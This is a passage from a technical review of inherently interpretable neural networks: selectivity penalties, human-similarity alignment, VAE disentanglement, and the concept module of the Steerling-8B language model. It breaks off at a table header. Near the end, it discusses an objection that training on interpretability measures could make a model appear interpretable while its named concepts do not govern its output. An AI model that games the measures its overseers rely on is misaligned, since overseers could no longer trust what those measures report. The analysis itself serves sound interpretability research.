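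Penalising selectivity improved accuracy or did little harm over a wide range of penalty strengths. On Tiny ImageNet, a small version of ImageNet with 200 classes, ResNet18 scored 51.57% with no penalty and 53.60% at α = −1, where the average selectivity index had dropped from 0.35 to 0.22. At α = −3 the index was 0.12 and accuracy was back to its level without a penalty. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy further. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ResNet20 could lose about 60% of its selectivity with no loss of accuracy, and 95% with a drop of about two points. VGG16 lost about half a point of accuracy when its selectivity fell to a fifth of its original level.

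Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy by a statistically significant amount even at the smallest reward Leavitt and Morcos tried. By α = 5, ResNet18's accuracy had fallen to about 25%. ResNet20's accuracy fell even more steeply. They also checked whether units had stopped responding to most images, which would also produce a high selectivity index, and found that most units still responded to at least 80% of inputs after accuracy had begun to fall.

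They also checked whether the penalty had just moved class selectivity from individual units to weighted combinations of units. The most selective combinations they found also became less selective as the penalty grew, except near the output.

The damage from rewarding selectivity fits the argument that giving each neuron one meaning wastes capacity. It is weaker evidence about human concepts, because the index measures how strongly a unit prefers one class, and most useful concepts apply to many classes. A unit that detected "has four legs" perfectly, with an average activation of 3 for 100 of the 200 classes and 0 for the rest, would have an index of only 0.34. That is about the average in an ordinary ResNet18, and the reward would push the unit toward a single species. The reward also applies to all the hidden convolutional units, which leaves no axes free for anything else, but Leavitt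 and Morcos got similar results when they restricted it to the first or last three layers. Their experiments cover only convolutional networks on image classification.

### Matching human judgments of similarity

Human knowledge can shape a hidden layer without anyone naming a concept. In an odd-one-out test, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least. The dataset THINGS holds 4.7 million such choices from 12,340 people, covering 1,854 objects. These choices show which objects people consider similar, and researchers can train a network so that the distances between its representations match those judgments.

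Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, left the image network itself unchanged and learned a linear map x → Mx + b on its final representation. For a triplet in which people judged a and b the closest pair, the loss is

L_human = −log [ exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)) ]

where S is the similarity of two mapped images. The "naive" version minimises this loss plus a penalty on the size of M. Another version, gLocal, minimises

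(1 − w)·L_human + w·L_local + λ‖M − cI‖²

L_local rises when an image's close neighbours change, and w sets the balance. The last term pulls M toward a rescaling by c, which would leave the arrangement of images unchanged. The table gives results for three CLIP networks. "Five examples" is the average accuracy of a simple classifier trained on five labelled images per class. Anomaly detection means spotting images that do not belong to a given class, and is scored by ROC-AUC.

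| Network | Map | Agreement with people | Five examples | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | None | 52.8% | 53.1% | 89.7% |
| | Naive | 59.9% | 41.2% | 90.8% |
| | gLocal | 59.9% | 55.0% | 91.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L | None | 46.7% | 67.7% | 90.2% |
| | Naive | 60.1% | 47.6% | 92.8% |
| | gLocal | 60.1% | 69.9% | 95.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L, larger training set (LAION-2B) | None | 47.5% | 71.1% | 94.8% |
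| | Naive | 60.5% | 50.7% | 93.1% |
| | gLocal | 60.4% | 72.3% | 96.7% |

The naive map lowered classification accuracy by 12 to 20 points, while gLocal raised it by one to two points and reached almost the same agreement with people. The naive map did worse because it lost fine distinctions. Three random pictures usually come from very different categories, so people's choices mostly reflect broad categories such as "animal" or "food", and L_human does nothing to preserve the difference between two breeds of dog. An image's nearest neighbour stayed the same in only 12.2% of cases after the naive map, compared with 76.3% after gLocal.

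The gains from gLocal were also largest on broad categories. On a test with 13 very general classes, where the test images came from subcategories absent from training, the first ViT-L rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. On the two most fine-grained tests, CIFAR-100 and a set of textures, versions of CLIP trained on the larger LAION collections lost 0.5 to 1.1 points. For networks trained only on ImageNet, gLocal improved accuracy on the tests with very general classes and changed little else. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that those networks lack some of the concepts people use. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) supports this. It found that food and animal concepts were easy to recover from networks, but that agreement with people was weak for sports-related and royal objects, especially in ImageNet models.

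A later method, AligNet, changes the network's own weights. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues first fitted a large vision model to the THINGS choices. They used this "teacher" to generate choices for a much larger set of ImageNet triplets, then trained other networks to reproduce those choices and the teacher's degree of uncertainty. On triplets from broadly different categories, the networks' agreement with the majority human choice rose from 36–57% to 66–69%.

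With a single labelled image per class, alignment improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset, and one network's score on a set of pet breeds was 2.7 times as high. Alignment also raised every network's accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that models tend to misclassify, by up to 9.5 points. These tests used very little labelled data or unfamiliar images, where a helpful restriction is most useful, so they do not show whether the aligned networks would still be ahead with plentiful labels.

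The kind of judgment matters as well. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, fine-tuned networks on NIGHTS, a dataset of people's choices about which of two variations looks more like a reference picture. The three pictures show roughly the same kind of thing but differ in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. The fine-tuned networks counted objects more accurately in 35 of 36 comparisons. They also improved in 16 of 20 comparisons on segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which object) and in 27 of 36 on estimating depth. Given a customer's photograph of a garment, a combination of three networks returned the shop's picture of the right item first 23.4% of the time, up from 13.5% before fine-tuning.

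The same fine-tuning made the networks worse at classifying natural images. Sundaram and colleagues suggest this is because pictures that look alike to people can belong to different classes when the categories differ only in fine detail. In segmentation, the effect depended on the network. DINO, trained without labels, improved on every measure. Its successor, DINOv2, became worse on four of ten, including a drop from 0.686 to 0.635 in overlap with the true outlines on one dataset. That dataset had helped shape DINOv2's original training data, so fine-tuning may have undone some of its specialisation.

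When Sundaram and colleagues fine-tuned on THINGS instead, counting and garment retrieval got worse. The AligNet and gLocal results also rely on THINGS, but they come mostly from classification, and gLocal includes a term that protects local structure. Training on human similarity judgments seems to help when the judgments concern the distinctions a task needs, and to hurt when it erases other distinctions.

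None of these methods produces named variables, so a user has no "striped wing" score to inspect or correct. They may still make a network easier to interpret. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that, across vision models, the interpretability of a model's features correlated strongly with how well the model matched human judgments about broad categories, but not judgments about fine visual detail. If that relationship is causal, training on choices like those in THINGS would make features more interpretable than training on choices about pose and layout, even though the pose and layout choices did more for counting and retrieval.

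## Disentanglement penalties

Concept whitening needs example images of each concept, and training on similarity judgments needs many human choices. Researchers designed disentanglement penalties to need neither, so the model has to learn variables that track independent factors, such as an object's size or horizontal position, from unlabelled data.

Most of this work uses the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image x into a short list of numbers z, the latent variables, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. For each latent variable the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The decoder then receives a random draw, z = μ + σε, where ε is noise from a standard bell curve. Training maximises

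E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first part, the reconstruction term, is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image, averaged over draws of z from the encoder's distribution for that image, q(z|x). The second part, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far q(z|x) lies from a standard normal distribution, p(z). For a single latent variable, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If the encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, the KL term is zero and the decoder receives pure noise. To convey anything about the image, the encoder has to move the mean or shrink the noise, and either one raises the KL term. For example, a mean of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives a KL term of about 2.25 nats.

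### Why a larger β discards information

The β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a number β, usually above 1:

E[log p(x|z)] − β·KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, show that the KL term, averaged over the dataset, is the sum of two parts:

I(x;z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z) is the distribution of the latent variables over all the images. The variables in p(z) are independent, so penalising the second part encourages disentanglement. But a β above 1 also increases the penalty on the first part, which is the information the latent variables carry about the image. Suppose recording a shape's rotation takes 3 nats of information and improves the reconstruction term by 8. At β = 1, recording it raises the objective by 5. At β = 4, the penalty is 12 nats, which is more than the improvement of 8, so training favours leaving the rotation out.

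Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, tested which details a model loses first. They gave a model the true factors behind simple pictures of white shapes, limited how much information could reach the decoder, and slowly raised the limit. At 3.1 nats the reconstructions showed only the shape's position. Its size appeared by 7.3 nats, its outline by 15.4 and its rotation by 23.8. Position came first because drawing a shape a few pixels out of place makes many pixels wrong. The penalty therefore tends to remove the details that affect the fewest pixels, and those may be the ones a person cares about.

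The same pressure can also push different factors into different latent variables. On images of a single blob that varied only in its two coordinates, an ordinary VAE spread the position over four latent variables, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two. Burgess and colleagues suggest that this happens because the encoder adds separate noise to each latent variable, so a model can encode position precisely and size roughly only if it keeps them in different variables.

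### FactorVAE and the cost in reconstruction

Kim and Mnih's own method, FactorVAE, leaves the ordinary VAE objective as it is and subtracts a penalty on the dependence between latent variables:

γ·KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁)q(z₂)…q(z_d))

This divergence, the total correlation, is zero only if the d latent variables are independent. For two jointly normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, it is about 0.51 nats. Unlike the decorrelation step in concept whitening, it also measures non-linear dependence. The total correlation is hard to compute directly, so Kim and Mnih estimate it by training a second network to tell real lists of latent values from shuffled ones, in which each value comes from a different image.

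Each trial of the disentanglement test holds one factor fixed, varies the others at random, and records which latent variable changes least. The score is the share of trials in which that variable correctly identifies the fixed factor. The table compares the settings that had the best average scores over ten random seeds. Reconstruction error is the negative of the reconstruction term.

| Dataset | Method | Disentanglement score | Reconstruction error |
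|---|---|---|---|
| 2D Shapes | β-VAE, β = 4 | about 0.73 | about 45 |
| 2D Shapes | FactorVAE, γ = 40 | about 0.82 | about 45 |
| 3D Shapes | β-VAE, β = 24 | similar to FactorVAE | 3570 |
| 3D Shapes | FactorVAE, γ = 36 | similar to β-VAE | 3515 |

On 2D Shapes, FactorVAE separated the factors better than the β-VAE at the same reconstruction error. On 3D Shapes, it reached a similar score with an error about 1.5% lower, though that percentage is hard to interpret because on colour images this measure stays above zero even for a perfect reconstruction. FactorVAE also scored much better than an ordinary VAE with hardly any increase in error. Much of the β-VAE's added reconstruction error therefore seems to come from penalising information, and disentanglement does not require that penalty. Neither method reliably captured the type of shape on 2D Shapes, or shape and size across seeds on 3D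 Shapes.

A larger experiment makes the choice of method look less important. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. The methods' scores overlapped heavily, and none was consistently best. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the rest.

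They also found that most of these penalties constrain the noisy draws, while users normally take the means as the representation. As the penalty grew stronger, the total correlation of the draws generally fell, but that of the means generally rose. The exception was a method that penalises correlations between the means directly.

### Attempts to ease the trade-off

Burgess and colleagues proposed gradually raising the permitted amount of information during training, so that the model can learn new factors without disturbing the ones it has already separated. They claim this avoids the loss of reconstruction accuracy. Locatello and colleagues compared the method with five others and found that it had no consistent advantage in disentanglement.

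*Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (Shi, 2026) addresses the problem that a strong KL penalty can shut some latent variables down completely. The method adds a reward, weighted by γ, for each latent variable's entropy, so that the variable takes a wide range of values and has room to carry information. Some versions also set a lower bound on the entropy. The table shows results on dSprites (also called 2D Shapes), measured by Kim and Mnih's disentanglement score.

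| Model | Reconstruction error | Disentanglement score |
|---|---|---|
| VAE (β = 1) | 31.2 | 0.745 |
| + entropy reward, γ = 1 | 19.5 | 0.712 |
| + entropy reward and lower bound, γ = 1 | 32.5 | 0.712 |
| β-VAE (β = 4) | 29.7 | 0.847 |
| + entropy reward, γ = 1 | 35.2 | 0.891 |
| + entropy reward and lower bound, γ = 1 | 46.2 | 0.880 |
| + entropy reward, γ = 0.36 | 40.4 | 0.868 |
| + entropy reward and lower bound, γ = 0.36 | 28.5 | 0.845 |

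The abstract reports a 38% cut in reconstruction error and the highest disentanglement score, but these results come from different models. None of the six variants improved on its baseline on both measures. Shi trained every model with ten random seeds and reported only the seed with the lowest reconstruction error in each family, so the results show what the method can do at its best. The two families use different seeds and cannot be compared with each other. Shi did not test FactorVAE, which was designed for the same trade-off.

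The experiments were also very small, so they give little indication of what would happen in a large model. The dSprites images are 64 pixels square, and the encoder had four convolutional layers and ten latent variables. The only other dataset was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits 28 pixels square. On MNIST, Shi removed latent variables one at a time as long as a digit classifier stayed above 90% accuracy, and the process stopped at two.

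### Performance on later tasks

Worse reconstruction and worse performance on a later task are different problems. A network can discard the exact shade of a background and still classify the object in front of it. Even when a nearly perfect reconstruction shows that the latent variables contain the information, a classifier may need many examples to extract it.

In *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings*, Klein, Carvalho and colleagues (2022) found that a stronger disentanglement penalty lowered classification accuracy on handwritten digits and retina scans but hardly changed reconstruction quality. They used β-TCVAE, a relative of FactorVAE in which β multiplies only the total correlation. They trained an encoder on about 98% of the images without labels, froze it, and trained a small classifier on its ten latent variables using the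 remaining 2%, with labels. Raising β from 1 to 4 lowered accuracy on the digits from 94.8% to 93.3% and balanced accuracy on the retina scans from 59.7% to 54.8%.

Each figure is an average of five runs. The drop on the digits is clearly larger than the noise, but the retina results varied by three to five points between runs, so the drop there is only about twice its standard error. Accuracy on a set of skin lesion images also tended to fall as β rose. The one exception was an artificial set of coloured digits in which the colour revealed the answer. Models scored 100% there on images like those in training, so there was probably no decline to detect.

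Freezing the encoder reduced accuracy far more than raising β did. When Klein and colleagues let the same pretrained encoder adapt to the task, it reached 82.8% accuracy on the retina scans, 23 points above the frozen encoder at β = 1, but nothing then keeps the latent variables disentangled. Adding latent variables also improved accuracy, but it made the representation too cluttered for people to inspect. An accuracy gap for this kind of model depends on whether the encoder is frozen, the number of latent variables, and β, and β may be the least important of the three.

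Supporters of disentanglement expected it to reduce the number of labelled examples needed for later tasks, because a classifier that needs only an object's size could read it from one variable and ignore the rest. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers to recover the true factors from each representation. They divided the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000, and found that better disentangled models did not reliably have a higher ratio. They warn against reading too much into this, since few of their models were well disentangled. Models trained with labels might do better.

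In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) found a more positive result with a harder task. They built puzzles like those in visual IQ tests. Each is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. The solver has to work out which properties stay constant along a row and choose among six answers. They trained 360 encoders with disentanglement methods and 3,600 reasoning networks on top of them. Early in training, the reasoning networks with better disentangled inputs were clearly more accurate.

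The advantage faded with more training. After 100,000 steps, disentanglement scores no longer correlated strongly with accuracy, and reconstruction error predicted it better. The benefit was clearest in the first 20,000 steps, which the study counts as few samples, but at 32 new puzzles per step that is 640,000 puzzles, a lot by ordinary standards. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the test on 3D shapes with encoders that had received some supervision, and again found a benefit only at low sample sizes. These results match the statistical argument that a restriction helps most when data are scarce. They also suggest that, with enough data, the amount of information a representation retains matters more than how neatly it is arranged.

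Both studies rank constrained models against one another, so neither measures an accuracy gap between constrained and unconstrained models. *DAReN* (2021) trains disentanglement and reasoning together and reports better reasoning than earlier systems, but it compares whole systems, so its results cannot isolate the effect of disentanglement.

The type of disentanglement also mattered. In van Steenkiste and colleagues' puzzles, early accuracy correlated most strongly with modularity, meaning that each latent variable tracks only one factor. It correlated less with compactness, meaning that each factor occupies only one or a few variables. Someone who wants to correct an object's size by changing a single number needs compactness too.

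### New combinations of familiar factors

Disentanglement might also help a model handle combinations it has never seen. Suppose the training pictures include small hearts and large squares but no large hearts. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) argues that a truly disentangled model should have no difficulty with a large heart, because it represents size and shape separately and has already seen hearts and large shapes. In an encouraging early experiment from *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018), a model trained without certain kinds of handwritten digit, such as thick sevens, could still reconstruct them.

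Later evidence is less favourable. Montero and colleagues have studied the question since 2021, and according to *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026), their 2024 work shows that highly disentangled models can still fail on new combinations when the factors interact, meaning that the effect of one factor on the image depends on another. Moving a shape to the left has the same effect on a square as on a heart, but a quarter turn leaves the square unchanged and visibly rotates the heart. A decoder that has never drawn a rotated heart cannot infer its appearance from rotated squares, even if its latent variables for shape and rotation are perfectly separate. *TPR-Attention* addresses interacting factors by changing the architecture so that the model explicitly stores role-value pairs, such as "colour" and "yellow".

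### Independent factors are not automatically human concepts

Even a successful disentanglement penalty only makes variables independent, but many human concepts are correlated. For example, suppose height and weight are each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. A model with one latent variable for height and one for weight then has a total correlation of 0.51 nats, which adds about 20 to its loss at γ = 40. A model that encodes their sum and difference instead incurs no penalty, because those are independent. The penalty therefore favours overall size and weight relative to height over the usual concepts of height and weight. Kim and Mnih acknowledge that their definition of disentanglement allows neither correlated factors nor hierarchies, and so suits synthetic data better than most realistic data.

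Even if the human concepts are independent, a model cannot identify them from images alone. Suppose size and brightness vary independently, each following a standard bell curve. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are also independent and follow the same curve. A decoder that starts from these mixtures can produce exactly the same images as one that starts from size and brightness. Locatello and colleagues prove that any set of independent factors, whatever their distributions, can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that every new variable depends on every original factor while the data look the same.

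Learning disentangled factors without labels therefore requires built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. The β-VAE's assumptions include separate noise for each latent variable and a loss computed pixel by pixel. These can lead the model to encode size separately from brightness, but only where the two affect the pixels to different degrees. In Shi's models, for example, one latent variable often encoded both the shape and size of the dSprites figures, and vertical position was sometimes split between two variables.

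People also have to decide what each latent variable stands for. Klein and colleagues did this by changing one variable at a time and looking at how the decoded image changed. In the skin-lesion model, they found variables for the lesion's size and the brightness of the skin. In the retina model, one variable mixed the trimmed edge of the scan with many other features. Klein and colleagues warn that a latent variable may not capture anything consistent, and that people may misinterpret one that does.

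Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable way to recognise a well-disentangled model without labels for the true factors. They tried reusing the penalty settings that had scored best on one dataset and measure. A new model with those settings matched or beat a randomly chosen one in 80.7% of trials on the same dataset and measure, but in only 54.9% on a different dataset and measure, which is little better than chance.

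In practice, learned factors match human concepts because of either labels or the choice of data. Every picture in dSprites was generated from five named factors that vary independently, so any method that recovers the independent factors also recovers human concepts. With photographs and text, a method that recovers independent factors may not recover human concepts. Locatello and colleagues recommend using some supervision, which can be as weak as information about which images belong together. Steerling-8B's training also includes an independence loss, but its known concepts come from labels.

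## Language models with a built-in concept module

A text classifier can use a concept bottleneck just as an image classifier can. An early version, Text Bottleneck Models, trained a linear predictor on concept labels written by GPT-4. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) notes that this labeling took several GPT-4 queries per text, which limited the method to 250 texts from a dataset. Its own method, CB-LLM, labels concepts without GPT-4 and works on datasets of over 500,000 texts. CB-LLM can also generate text, while earlier bottlenecks for language could only classify it.

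The concept lists for such models are suited to a particular task. The Guide Labs team notes in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that CB-LLM's concepts for AGNews, a dataset of news articles, include world, sport, business and technology news. These are also the dataset's categories. A bottleneck loses almost no accuracy when a concept restates the answer, but a model that predicts every kind of text has no such short list.

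Guide Labs built Steerling-8B for that general task. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an early design in which every prediction had to pass through concepts, some labelled in advance and others learned by the model. The finished model, released in February 2026, added a third path, a residual that carries whatever the concepts miss.

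### How the module splits a prediction

After the last of Steerling-8B's 32 transformer layers, each position in the text has a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model multiplies h by a table W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to give every token a score (a logit). In Steerling-8B, the concept module first writes the hidden state as a sum of three parts:

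h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from 33,732 known concepts. A small network, the known head, gives each concept an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a learned vector Kᵢ of 4,096 numbers, and k̂ is the sum of all the kᵢKᵢ. An unknown head computes û in the same way from 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels. The residual ε is h − k̂ − û.

The output layer is linear, so the score of any token y splits exactly into the same three parts:

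ℓ_y = k̂ᵀW_y + ûᵀW_y + εᵀW_y

Suppose the token "stock" scores 9, with 3 from known concepts, 5 from unknown ones and 1 from the residual. The known concepts might be "investing", which contributes 2, and "risk", which contributes 1. If a user sets the activation of "investing" to zero and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged, the score drops by exactly 2.

The three parts always add up to h, so in normal use the trained model gives the same output as it would if the output layer read h directly. The module therefore removes no information. Any restriction comes from training, which uses several penalties. Training also randomly drops the residual, at a rate of 10% and later 30%, so that the model learns to depend on it less.

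The module has more than eight known concepts for every dimension of the hidden state, so the concepts' vectors must overlap. Changing one concept can therefore raise or lower the scores of words that belong to others. The Guide Labs team nevertheless claims that the module avoids superposition because every concept has its own vector.

### What the training rewards

The main training loss measures how well the model fills in masked tokens from h̄. Three other losses, each with a weight of 1, shape the concepts.

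The concept loss compares the known activations with the machine-written labels. A label applies to a whole passage and doesn't say which tokens express the concept. The model therefore combines its activations into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − k_T)

where T is the number of tokens in the passage. An activation of just 0.01 at each of 150 tokens gives a probability of 78%. To predict that a concept is absent, the model has to keep its activation very close to zero throughout the passage.

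The reconstruction loss trains the unknown head to match h minus the known part, where the known part is computed from the true labels. The independence loss penalises linear correlation between û and k̂ so that the unknown concepts don't duplicate the known ones. Neither loss requires an unknown concept to mean anything to a person. During the main training run, both losses adjust only the unknown head, so the concept loss is the only concept penalty that acts on the transformer.

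The developers also guard against leakage by replacing the predicted known concepts with the true labels before the output layer. They do this at every step at first and half the time later, then phase it out in a final stage called mid-training. Koh and colleagues' independent bottleneck trains its final step only on true concepts for the same reason.

In a smaller test model, the Guide Labs team reduced the use of true labels to zero early in training. The model's loss and benchmark scores hardly changed, but its concept vectors matched their names much less well, so benchmark scores can't be used to check whether the names still fit. A judging model looked at the words each vector promoted most and rated their fit with the concept's name from 1 to 5. The average was about 2.6, compared with 3.7 when true labels continued to replace half the predictions.

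### Steerling-8B against other open models

The table shows accuracy in percent on seven benchmarks. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, WinoGrande tests whether it can identify which noun a pronoun refers to, and PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning. MMLU covers exam questions in many subjects, ARC-Challenge covers school science, GSM8K covers school mathematics, and MATH covers competition mathematics.

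| Benchmark | Steerling-8B | LLaMA 2 7B | DeepSeek 7B | LLaMA 3 8B | Gemma 1 7B | LLaDA 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 76.0 | 75.4 | 79.1 | 81.2 | 70.5 | 83.8 |
| WinoGrande | 64.2 | 72.5 | 70.5 | 77.3 | 72.3 | 74.8 | 77.2 |
| PIQA | 75.9 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 80.6 | 81.2 | 73.6 | 80.1 |
| MMLU | 46.4 | 45.9 | 48.2 | 65.4 | 64.3 | 65.9 | 63.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 53.1 | 53.2 | 45.9 | 79.8 |
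| GSM8K | 44.4 | 13.1 | 17.4 | 48.7 | 46.4 | 70.3 | 67.5 |
| MATH | 8.0 | 4.3 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 19.1 |
| Average | 51.6 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 61.8 | 67.3 |

Guide Labs describes Steerling-8B as within about 10% of these models on average, but that average includes two older models that Steerling-8B beats. The other four average 62.4, almost 11 points more than Steerling-8B, and lead it by 17 to 20 points on MMLU.

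The concept module may account for little of this gap, because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Steerling-8B's training also had problems unrelated to its concepts. The share of masked tokens rose from around 20% to around 80% over the main run, which left the model with too little context to learn from. MMLU accuracy peaked near the midpoint and then fell by about a quarter. Only slightly over 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion training tokens were mathematics or code.

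Mid-training on another 150 billion tokens addressed both problems. Accuracy rose from 29.8% to 46.4% on MMLU and from 14.0% to 44.4% on GSM8K. A short comparison from the same starting point supports the developers' diagnosis of the masking problem. After 10 billion more tokens, MMLU accuracy was 41.6% with evenly spread masking rates and 28.0% with heavy masking.

The figures for the other models come from their developers' reports, which may have used different test settings, and the effect of this is unclear. The comparison also favours Steerling-8B by omitting programming, where it scored only 8.5% on HumanEval and 11.0% on MBPP, two standard tests.

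Diffusion is harder to classify as a confound, because Guide Labs chose it partly for interpretability. A diffusion model learns what a missing token looks like, so users can measure a word's influence by comparing the output with and without that word. It also predicts several tokens together, which suits concepts that span a phrase. Any accuracy lost by choosing diffusion is arguably attributable to the whole design, but not to the concept module, which also works in autoregressive models. LLaDA 8B, another diffusion model, scores ten points higher on average than Steerling-8B, but it used more compute and different data.

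Guide Labs did not publish an unconstrained 8-billion-parameter model with the same backbone, data and training schedule. Such a control would show much of how the concept module affects accuracy and capability, but it would have been expensive, since the main run alone took about 161,000 GPU-hours. For benchmark accuracy, the closest substitute comes from Ismail and colleagues, who trained models of three sizes on the same data, with and without a concept module. At each size, the two models had nearly the same average accuracy on five benchmarks.

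### Removing the residual

In the most direct test of a stricter constraint, the Guide Labs team trained two versions of a model with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone on about 30 billion tokens, one with the residual and one without it. Removing the residual forced every prediction to come from known and unknown concepts alone. Accuracy on HellaSwag fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing among the four possible endings gives 25%, so the stricter model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. Its validation loss also stayed higher throughout training.

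The developers kept the residual because of this penalty and because they did not know how the penalty would change in larger models. The five-point gap is between two constrained models, so it measures the effect of tightening the constraint, not the full effect of having one. Even the stricter version could use about 100,000 unnamed concepts. None of the published ablations tests a model that must predict text from its named concepts alone, so the accuracy loss from that restriction remains unmeasured.

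Some of the penalty may come from how the developers built the unknown part. At Steerling-8B's size, a full table of unknown concept vectors would hold about 414 million numbers. The developers replaced it with the product of two smaller tables that hold 27 million in total, which confines û to 256 dimensions. The hidden state of the 1.5-billion-parameter model has 2,304 dimensions, so removing the residual left the unknown part few dimensions to represent everything that the known concepts missed.

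Another ablation supports this explanation. With a full table, the concepts accounted for about 90% of the output, compared with 80% for the compressed version, and benchmark performance was about the same. But the developers changed one setting at a time, so they never tested a full table with the residual removed. That combination might have lost less accuracy.

This could also help explain why Ismail and colleagues found almost no gap with a design that had no residual. Their formula gives each unknown concept its own vector and includes no compression, but they don't describe the models in enough detail to confirm that this made the difference.

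Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual after training had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the ablation, because the two tests measure different things. The ablated model never had a residual, while Steerling-8B had one throughout training and had been prepared by random dropping to work without it.

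The residual may matter more for learning than for the finished model's predictions. The main loss can flow directly back to the transformer through the residual, but the developers block it from flowing back through the unknown head's predictions, so a model without a residual may learn more slowly. If so, developers might be able to train with a residual and then gradually remove it with less harm to performance. The announcement's result is encouraging on this point, but multiple-choice benchmarks can miss a drop in quality that would show up in next-word prediction.

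### How much the named concepts contribute

The company's headline measure, "concept contribution", is the share of a token's score that comes from the concept module:

(|k̂ᵀW_y| + |ûᵀW_y|) / (|k̂ᵀW_y| + |ûᵀW_y| + |εᵀW_y|)

Steerling-8B averages 0.876 on this measure, up from 0.851 before mid-training. But the measure counts known and unknown concepts together. In the "stock" example, known concepts contribute 3, unknown concepts 5, and the residual 1, which gives 8/9, or 89%. The result would still be 89% if known concepts contributed nothing and unknown concepts contributed 8.

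The Guide Labs team gives no separate figure for the known concepts. In one example it published, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The largest contributions to part of the answer are 0.017 from "Risk and Danger" and 0.011 from "Investing and Capital Markets". The concept names are plausible, but without a stated scale, readers cannot tell what share of the answer these concepts explain.

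Using absolute values can also make the concepts look more important than they are. Suppose the known concepts add 6 to a score, the unknown ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 2. The measure puts the concepts' share at 11/13, or 85%, although their net contribution is only 1 of the 3 points.

Guide Labs also reports that the model detects known concepts in unfamiliar text with a ROC-AUC of 96.2%. This is good evidence that the known head detects what its labels describe. As with a probe, however, it is not good evidence that the model's predictions depend on that head.

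A more informative test would replace both û and ε with fixed averages and count how often the most likely token stays the same. This would adapt Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score by treating everything unnamed as a side channel. The score would probably be low for ordinary text, because about 33,600 of the known concepts describe content and only about 80 describe tone, while the model also has to get grammar and spelling right.

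### Whether the labels govern the output

A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* objects that the training could make the model look interpretable without the listed concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. It calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the measures people use to check it. Such training can improve the measures without improving what they are supposed to indicate. For example, the concept loss rewards the model for activating "medicine" on medical text, but the model could do this perfectly while predicting the text's words almost entirely from the unknown concepts.

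The additive design partly addresses this objection. The known activations feed directly into the token scores, so a concept with a large stated contribution does affect the output, and users could see if a concept had no effect because its contribution would be close to zero. In this respect the module is more reliable than a separate explanation the model learns to write alongside its answer.

But a concept's name can be inaccurate even when the arithmetic is exact. The Guide Labs team acknowledges this with the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. The sum would correctly give the variable's effect on the output, but users would misunderstand the cause. The split also covers only the final step. If earlier layers had already determined the answer on some other basis, the concepts could describe the output words without revealing what led to them.

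The match between concept vectors and their names is stronger evidence, because no loss in the main run trained it directly. The average rating was 3.73 out of 5 before mid-training and 3.77 afterwards. The later score is less independent, because by then the developers had explicitly trained concepts to promote related words.

The ratings also depend on a single judge, Mistral-Small, which had helped write the concept names. In a small human study, eight people rated how well the names of 34 concepts fit words typical of the labelled text. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and the human-written ones 3.50. This suggests the names make sense to people, but the study did not test whether Steerling-8B uses the concepts as named.

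Steering tests whether a concept vector can change what the model writes. The developers add the vector to the hidden states of masked tokens in several transformer layers, then let the model generate text. Mistral-Small rates the text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expresses the concept and on how well it reads. The table gives averages over 72 randomly chosen concepts. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

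| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
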